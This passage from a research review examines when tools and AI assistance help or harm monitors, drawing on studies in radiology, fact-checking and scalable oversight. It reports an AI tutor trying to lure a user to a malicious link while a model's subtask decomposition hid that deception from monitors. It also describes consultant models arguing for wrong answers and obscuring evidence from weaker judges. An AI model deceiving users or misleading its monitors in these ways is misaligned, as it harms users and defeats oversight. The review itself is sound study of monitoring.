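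The aid's users estimated its reliability at about 82%, both for reporting events and for giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. Overestimating the aid therefore doesn't explain these errors. Users who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had let them hand off responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. The aid didn't improve users' tracking or make the work feel easier, so they seem to have gained little from the attention they saved.

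Skitka then tried some remedies with a further 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling participants that they must check. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but errors of omission stayed the same. This may be because a wrong instruction gives a forewarned person something to check, while nothing prompts a check when the tool is silent.

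### Wrong prompts in medicine

Students at a simulator might be careless in ways that professionals are not. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied professionals who read breast X-rays for British screening centres, using a tool that marked areas that might show cancer. An earlier trial with 50 readers had found that the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. To see what happened when the tool failed, Alberdi and colleagues deliberately chose 60 cases that included 30 cancers, only ten of which the tool had marked correctly.

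Twenty readers judged the cases with the tool's output. Another 19 later judged them without it.

| Cancers | Recalled with the tool | Recalled without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All (30) | 52% | 68% |

Readers with the tool also recalled fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%, though this difference could be due to chance. Calculated from these averages, accuracy fell by about six points, from 77% to 71%, while Alberdi and colleagues report a drop of eight. Sensitivity (d′) fell only from 1.55 to 1.33, but the decision threshold doubled from 0.31 to 0.62, so readers with the tool had mainly become less willing to flag a case.

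The right-hand column also shows that the readers' errors overlapped with the tool's. Readers who never saw the tool's output caught 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly, but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray, but the difference between the groups remained when Alberdi and colleagues excluded them. A more serious weakness is that they added the unaided group only after seeing the first results, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random.

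Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. Either habit could have been sensible with the tool they knew from the earlier trial, which caught roughly 70% of cancers. In this set it caught a third, and many readers didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. A monitor that trusts a tool the right amount on one set of cases may therefore lose accuracy when the cases change.

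Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had the same radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, to avoid comparing different readers. Half the images showed lung cancer. The radiologists did the first reading unaided. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from an AI program, but the experimenters had written them all. These results were wrong on 12 images, with four cancers marked normal and eight healthy chests marked abnormal.

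The radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time when unaided and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with the sham results. On the eight healthy chests, they wrongly asked for a follow-up scan 51.4% of the time when unaided and between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time with the sham results. Among the ways of presenting the sham results, misses were lowest when a box marked the suspicious area on images that the supposed program labeled abnormal. The analysis included only five radiologists, and the unaided reading always came first.

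Overall accuracy may well still have risen. In the worst condition, the wrong results led each radiologist to misread about four more of the 12 cases. A gain of about five percentage points on the other 78 images would have offset that, and Bernstein and colleagues report that the radiologists were more accurate when the results were right.

### Better routine work, worse failures

The same trade-off appears across 18 experiments that compared lower with higher degrees of automation, including Manzey and colleagues' work with a simulated life-support system. People with more automation generally did better while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown.

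The trade-off was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure is based on very few studies. When an aid only identifies a fault, its user still has to work out what to do, and that practice may help when the aid fails. But these results apply only indirectly to a monitor whose tool keeps working and is sometimes wrong, because taking over from a broken machine is a different task from spotting a wrong verdict.

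### Too little use of a good aid

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting an aid too little. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked students to judge whether images made of random dots contained more orange or more blue. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared. The experimenters truthfully told the students that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after each student's answer they said whether it was correct.

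Three experiments, with about 40 people in each, gave nearly the same result. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have reached 93% by copying the aid every time. Someone who weighed both opinions ideally could have done even better. If the person's and the aid's errors are independent, the best attainable d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. With a d′ of about 2 for the person and 3 for the aid, that gives 3.6, or roughly 96% correct.

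Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with several simple strategies. A person who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin ends up halfway between their own accuracy and the aid's, which corresponds to c = w = 0.5 in the formula above. Participants did a little better, about as well as if they had sided with the aid in a randomly chosen two thirds of disagreements. Showing them how strong the aid's evidence was on each image had no detectable benefit, and neither did awarding points for correct answers.

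Such under-reliance loses much of a good aid's benefit, but it doesn't make people less accurate than they would be without the aid. With these accuracies, the aid would have done harm only if participants had followed it more than about 2.5 times as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The difficulty doesn't seem to lie in combining two opinions as such. In a similar task with an equally good aid, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combined their judgements far more efficiently than a person and a machine did.

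## Whether weaker monitors lose more than stronger ones

The condition for harm doesn't imply that weak monitors are the most likely to suffer from a bad tool, even though they are less able to notice its mistakes. Suppose the earlier monitor, which is right 75% of the time alone, and a weaker one, which is right 55% of the time alone, both use the earlier tool, which is right 60% of the time. As before, errors are independent, and both monitors switch to the tool's answer in half of all disagreements.

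| Accuracy | Stronger monitor | Weaker monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75% | 55% |
| With the tool, where it is right | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| With the tool, where it is wrong | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| With the tool, overall | 67.5% | 57.5% |

The tool lowers the stronger monitor's accuracy by 7.5 points and raises the weaker one's by 2.5. Even on the cases where the tool is wrong, the stronger monitor loses more accuracy, because it got more of those cases right without the tool.

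The weaker monitor can still lose more accuracy if it is worse at telling when the tool is wrong. The stronger monitor loses accuracy once it is more than half as likely to switch when the tool is wrong as when the tool is right. The weaker monitor would have to be more than 1.23 times as likely to switch when the tool is wrong. A tool whose mistakes look especially convincing to a novice might have that effect, but gullibility alone would not.

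The effect of a verdict depends on how well the monitor judges cases compared with its tool, not compared with the system it watches. A small model that checks a frontier model's code may be a much worse programmer than the frontier model and still judge code better than a crude detector does. If an overseer replaced the monitor at 55% with the one at 75% but kept the same detector, the detector would go from helping to hurting. This applies to weakness at judging cases, not at operating tools.

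### The best readers and a cancer-marking tool

The mammography trial with 50 readers found no significant average effect of the cancer-marking tool, but that average could have hidden gains for some readers and losses for others. To check, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. The readers were 30 radiologists, five breast clinicians and 15 radiographers. Each had read the same 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the tool and once without.

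Povyakalo and colleagues used readings done without the tool to score both cancers and readers. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's discriminating ability was the share of cancers they recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy women they recalled. The researchers then fitted two regression models, one for readings with the tool and one for readings without it, to predict the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They estimated the tool's effect as the difference between the two predictions.

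After seeing where the estimates turned from positive to negative, the researchers split the readers and cancers into groups and went back to the raw results. Among the 44 less discriminating readers, the tool raised sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity to the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

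| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 82% | 27% |
| 44 less discriminating readers, unaided | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers, unaided | 92% | 40% |

The loss was among the best six readers, as the condition for harm would lead us to expect. On the harder cancers, the tool was nearly as good as most readers but well below these six, so they had the most to lose by deferring to it. The size of the loss is harder to believe, because it would bring them down to about 26%, as if they had copied the tool on every hard cancer.

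The true loss was probably smaller. The analysis was exploratory, as Povyakalo and colleagues say, and drawing the dividing lines after seeing the pattern tends to exaggerate the differences between groups. The 14.5-point estimate also rests on only about 90 judgements by six people. Regression to the mean may explain some of the loss, since some readers will have ranked among the best partly through luck in the unaided session, and that luck wouldn't carry over to a second reading. The best six led the others by 11 points on the harder cancers. If that lead had been entirely luck, it would have disappeared on a second reading even without the tool, which would account for about three quarters of the loss. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression mattered much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, so this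 is only weak evidence.

A much larger experiment shows how misleading regression to the mean can be. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. When the same X-rays were used to measure both a radiologist's unaided error and the benefit from the AI, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more, with roughly 0.3 points of extra benefit for each extra point of unaided error. When unaided error was measured on one set of X-rays and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

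Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict the benefit either. The AI's accuracy did matter, because its errors made radiologists perform worse. But the AI's average benefit in this experiment was close to zero, so weaker radiologists had little opportunity to gain more than stronger ones.

Elsewhere, weaker readers do seem to gain more. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, reports that trainees, junior doctors and other non-specialists generally improved more with AI than experienced radiologists did. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same tendency in several studies, although many had only one reader at a given level of experience. Regression to the mean can't easily explain these results, because a reader's years of experience don't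 depend on luck with the test cases.

### Who is misled when the tool is wrong

Average effects combine cases where the tool was right with cases where it was wrong. When experiments plant wrong suggestions, less experienced users usually do worse on those cases than more experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

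| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, but the very experienced were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced when the suggestions were wrong. The inexperienced were also the most easily led to rate a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

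These figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct with their accuracy when it was wrong, so they don't measure how much accuracy anyone lost by having the tool. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers acknowledged they had no readings without AI. An inexperienced radiologist might have rated many of those 12 mammograms wrongly anyway. Weighting the two columns by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions gives overall accuracies of roughly 62%, 64% and 71%, but without a baseline we can't tell whether any of the three groups gained or lost accuracy.

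Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did measure a baseline. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the walls of arteries, in 20 brain scans. They read every scan with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. The program had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm in half the scans.

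Without the program, the inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements that these wrongly marked vessels had no aneurysm. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up scan 21 times instead of nine. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements both with and without the program. The moderately experienced readers became slightly more suspicious with it, but the change could be due to chance.

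Yet the inexperienced readers also had the most to gain. They detected 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program. The more experienced readers already found nearly every aneurysm, so the program could add little. The inexperienced readers' specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66% with the program, though this drop, too, could be due to chance.

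Whether the inexperienced readers became more accurate overall depends on how common aneurysms are. If half of all patients had one, their accuracy would rise from 75% to 83%. At the 2% prevalence that Kim and colleagues give for the general population, it would fall from 81% to 67%. The second comparison probably makes the program look worse than it is, because the researchers chose half the scans specifically because the program had raised false alarms on them. They also didn't select any scans in which the program missed an aneurysm, so the experiment can't show which readers such misses would mislead.

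### One assistant and three levels of skill

The two kinds of result are compatible. A less skilled monitor can lose more than a skilled one where the tool is wrong, gain far more where it is right, and so become more accurate overall. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows all of this. Fifty-eight volunteers from a citizen-science project watched short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. They judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI assistant that was right 75% of the time, and then judged 40 more with its help. The researchers sorted them into three groups by their accuracy without the assistant.

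| Group | People | Alone | With the assistant | Where it was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 36% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 60% |
| Most accurate | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 80% |

The last two columns are calculated from the rates at which each group agreed with the assistant. If the videos the assistant got wrong were of ordinary difficulty, the least accurate group lost about 15 points on them and the most accurate group about eight. But on the videos the assistant got right, which were three times as common, the least accurate group gained about 26 points and the most accurate only three.

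The groups were sorted by the same scores that served as the baseline, so regression to the mean could have inflated the least accurate group's gain. An earlier practice round, which was not used for sorting, provides a rough check. The groups scored 53%, 68% and 83% in that round, so most of the gain looks real. The most accurate group may even have benefited slightly, since its 88% baseline probably overstates its usual accuracy.

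No one in the least accurate group did worse with the assistant, but 11 of the 33 people in the middle group did. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that people about as good as their assistant find it hardest to know when to follow it. Chance may also explain much of this, because a person's score on 40 videos can easily move by seven points either way. Of the six people in the middle group who said they had ignored the assistant, four also did worse, and its advice can hardly have caused that.

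The kind of mistake the assistant made also mattered. The volunteers recognized flowing vessels 75% of the time but stalled ones only 57% of the time. One version of the assistant caught 95% of the stalled vessels but recognized only 55% of the flowing ones, a second had the opposite bias, and a third was balanced. All three were right 75% of the time overall. With the first version, the middle group's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, higher than the assistant's own 75%. With each of the other two, it rose by about four points, which could be due to chance. Only eight people in the middle group used the first version, but the result is plausible because that version corrected the mistakes people tended to make, and its own mistakes were mostly about flowing vessels, which people could judge for themselves.

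### When people are better than their tools

Across many experiments, tools less accurate than their users usually haven't done harm, whereas they always would if people had no discernment. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways.

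People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When the AI was better than the person, people with AI did 0.74 better than people alone but 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, people with AI did 0.46 better than people alone. People gained in both cases, but they gained more when they were weaker than the AI.

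Two tasks from a single experiment, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People could have reached the hotel-review result by following the AI in about 78% of disagreements, equally often whether it was right or wrong. Following it that indiscriminately could not have produced the bird result at any rate. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they must have switched to its answer at least 65% of the time when only the AI was right, and at most 22% of the time when only they were right.

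Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the experiments with radiologists, but here the stronger and weaker judges worked on different tasks. The AI's mistakes about birds may have been easier to see. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, which would have helped them decide when to trust it.

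Even a poor tool can sometimes help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave student and qualified radiographers an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong and when students read images that showed an injury or disease. The participants answered before seeing the feedback and could then revise, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the images again.

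The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time the gain over people alone was large where the AI was stronger, but not where the human was. It is therefore less clear than it seemed in 2024 that strong monitors gain from weaker tools. However, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, and many of the tasks involved creating something rather than judging it.

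A tool far better than its user doesn't guarantee a large gain either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained only about a ninth of what they could have gained by copying the model's answers.

Discernment may also depend on whether people find out when the tool was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. The average result, relative to the better of human and AI, was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference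 is tentative, and none of the experiments tested feedback by giving it to only some participants. If feedback does matter, most of these experiments understate what people can learn to do with a tool. They may still be a fair guide to AI oversight, where a monitor often gets no feedback on the cases it passed.

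## Verdicts, explanations and evidence as different kinds of help

Most of the tools discussed so far gave the monitor a conclusion, such as an alarm or a diagnosis. Search results and quotations provide only evidence, which can also mislead but contains no ready answer to copy. Explanations fall between the two because they include reasons that the monitor could check, but those reasons support a particular answer.

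### Ten versions of one fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues compared these kinds of help by showing raters different parts of the same assistant's output. The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that reached this verdict as its confidence.

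The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, because a developer could leave the others to the AI. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Ten groups, averaging about 72 raters each, judged them with different displays. In the table, "up" and "down" mark statistically significant changes from the unaided group.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
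|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | up, to 79.3% | no clear change (64.0%) | up, to 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence (two groups) | up | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict alone | up | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | up | down | no clear change |
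| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | up, to 86% | down, to about 45% | no clear change (69.8%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | up, to 84% | down | no clear change |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change (64.9%) |

The 45% is calculated from the other two values in its row. One figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's other numbers.

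When the AI was right, raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts made about half as many mistakes as unaided raters. When it was wrong, they gave about a quarter fewer correct answers than unaided raters, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw only search results and quotations made about 28% fewer mistakes than unaided raters when the AI was right, and gave no fewer correct answers when it was wrong.

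One likely reason is that the AI's evidence could be sound even when its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as right or wrong on each case by its final verdict alone. If the AI found the right quotation but misread it, a rater who saw only the quotation could still read it correctly.

The harm when verdicts were wrong is the firmest of these results, while the overall benefit of evidence is less certain. That benefit was the only significant gain among nine comparisons with the unaided group, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence display was also not significantly better overall than the displays that added reasoning and verdicts to it.

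Evidence also had an advantage because the AI was so often wrong on these sentences. If raters responded the same way elsewhere, the display with verdicts would work better than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller displays worked better than evidence where the AI was more confident. Verdicts are therefore most useful when the AI is likely to be right, which is also when an overseer has less need for a person to check them.

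Neither warnings nor a bonus prevented over-reliance. The panel displayed several warnings, and the instructions told raters to be critical of what it showed. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Every version of the assistant also slowed raters down, so an overseer with a fixed number of paid hours would gain less than the table suggests.

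### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, who now had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a detectable difference, perhaps because practised raters could find the same material themselves. The full display with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

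The condition for harm predicts a change in this direction. If errors are independent, a tool that is right 60.5% of the time harms a monitor that is right 67.3% of the time only if the monitor gives in to wrong verdicts more than 0.74 times as readily as to right ones. For a monitor that is right 74.1% of the time, the limit is 0.54. In the earlier wave, the ratio was about 0.53 for raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts, so practised raters with the same habits would have gained almost nothing. This roughly matches the result when the display left out the confidence score, where accuracy did not change significantly. With the score, raters did worse than their earlier habits would predict.

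A test of a monitoring tool can therefore go out of date even if the tool stays the same. Here, the monitors had become better at judging, but the assistant had not.

### Explanations and persuasion

An explanation might expose a flaw that the monitor could not see from the verdict alone, which would improve the monitor's discernment. Or it might make the verdict more convincing whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues reported the second pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), and *Is That Clear?* (2026) still summarizes the research as showing that explanations can increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations without making the person and AI together better than either alone. In the earlier formula, such an explanation raises both c and w, the chances of switching to a right and to a wrong verdict. If it raises them in the same proportion, it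 magnifies whatever effect the verdict already had, good or bad.

A more recent experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a milder version. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations helped somewhat on balance, but according to the paper, this isn't evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

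People are poor judges of what helps them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated how well different explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before answering, and the highest to explanations generated independently afterwards to support the answer. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was right, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in fact-checking with 406 crowdworkers and journalists. The explanations made the AI's output seem clearer and more useful, but they didn't consistently improve performance and sometimes led to overconfidence.

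Explanations improve discernment on some tasks, though. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
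| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people who saw its explanations did much better than they would have by copying its answers. But the comparison group saw the AI's answers without explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much anyone gained over working alone.

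The difference may come from the type of task. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. An explanation of why a bridge opened in 1932 may read just as smoothly, but the reader needs another source to check it. This would also explain why sources seem to work better than explanations in factual tasks. In earlier research summarized in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong ones.

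People use evidence when it is easy to reach. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants gave more weight to the evidence behind the AI's output than to anything else, whether or not they also saw explanations. Placing the evidence beside the output made people engage with sources much more than the usual links do. Participants also found explanations useful for spotting where the AI might be unreliable.

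### Adopting right answers without catching wrong ones

A tool could offer two candidate answers instead of a single verdict. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions from nine datasets covering reading comprehension, factual research, science, reasoning and the detection of deception. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was considerably more accurate than the paid online participants. For the questions on which the AI was least confident, one group saw its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. For another group, the AI broke each question into subtasks, had people help with those on which its confidence was low, and assembled the final answer itself.

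| Accuracy on 122 low-confidence questions | People alone | With two suggestions | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

The AI's suggestions raised accuracy by about ten points, mostly on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were not very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

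Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It was not over-reliance in the stricter sense of doing worse with help than alone, because accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong. But people working alone answered only 19.3% of those questions correctly, so accuracy could not have fallen much.

The second suggestion helped less than one might hope. When Xu and colleagues read individual cases, they found that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by directing a reader to one part of a long text. On tedious questions, a wrong suggestion could lead people to skip work they would otherwise have done carefully.

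The subtasks had a failure more important for monitoring on the 17 of 122 questions that asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. People alone were right in about half of their judgements on these questions, but with the subtasks every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of them about the tutor's conduct. A careful monitor could therefore have answered every subtask correctly and still missed the deception. Seventeen questions is a small sample, though, and a better prompt might fix the problem.

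### Fact-checkers who trust themselves too much

A person can accept too many wrong verdicts and still reject too many right ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the second problem in an experiment with true and false statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web. They also saw a probability that the statement was true, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced without web access, but the display gave no evidence or reasoning for it. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of statements given a probability of 70% were true.

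In the second stage of the experiment, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's probabilities and 72.3% with them. They would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. In the first stage, they were right about 62% of the time on statements that the AI gave an even chance of being true. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it.

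In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimated how participants combined their own information with the AI's, then calculated the effect of correcting each bias separately. Giving the AI's probability its proper weight would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while doing the same for people's own information would raise it by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2. Telling these fact-checkers that the AI was reliable would do little good, because they already believed it. In earlier research by the same group, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in themselves.

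The experiment also measured displacement, the loss of checking that people would have done without the tool. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it gave even odds, but their own information became only slightly less accurate. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI rated probably false, where that information alone would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Less effort is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a tool has lowered accuracy.

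### Leaving confident cases to the AI

If people do worse than the AI where it is confident and better where it is unsure, an overseer can use routing by confidence, keeping the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and having people judge the rest. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI judged the sentences on which its confidence was above 62%, and was right on about 92% of them. On the other 280, the majority votes of unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' votes on those sentences raised accuracy across the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

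Jain and colleagues then gave a larger group the search results and quoted evidence. The group's majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this group, so some of the gain probably came from practice. In the third wave, practised raters reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

| Overall accuracy | AI alone | Routing to unaided people | Routing to assisted people |
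|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, earlier waves | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, third wave | 87.7% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 73.3% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

Assistance added almost nothing to routing except in the first row, where it is unclear how much practice contributed. This is partly because people saw only a minority of cases, so even a large improvement on those would barely change the total. The result also suggests that choosing which cases a monitor judges can matter more than giving it another tool.

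Routing works only if the AI's confidence is lower where people could correct it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. The actual gain of 0.4 points was too small to distinguish from chance. On the questions about deception, the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so routing by confidence could not pick out the transcripts that needed a person.

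People also add less through routing as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues projected their results to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search. They predict that people who saw Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves would be right 83.0% of the time. The best routing would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy, 0.3 percentage points above the AI alone. The projection assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. It may overstate what people could add, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

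### Advisers that argue for one side

An adviser that is trying to persuade the monitor is a harder case. Researchers study it through *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge can question it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared the two across many tasks, with weaker language models as judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), that study and two others found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

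Assigning the sides in this way makes harm likely, because it gives the judge a tool that is right exactly half the time. A judge that is right 75% of the time alone and gives in to the consultant in half of their disagreements, whichever side is right, would fall to 62.5%. A more capable consultant is more persuasive but is right no more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultancy of this kind tests how a monitor copes with a misleading adviser. It provides weaker evidence about open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer and is usually right.

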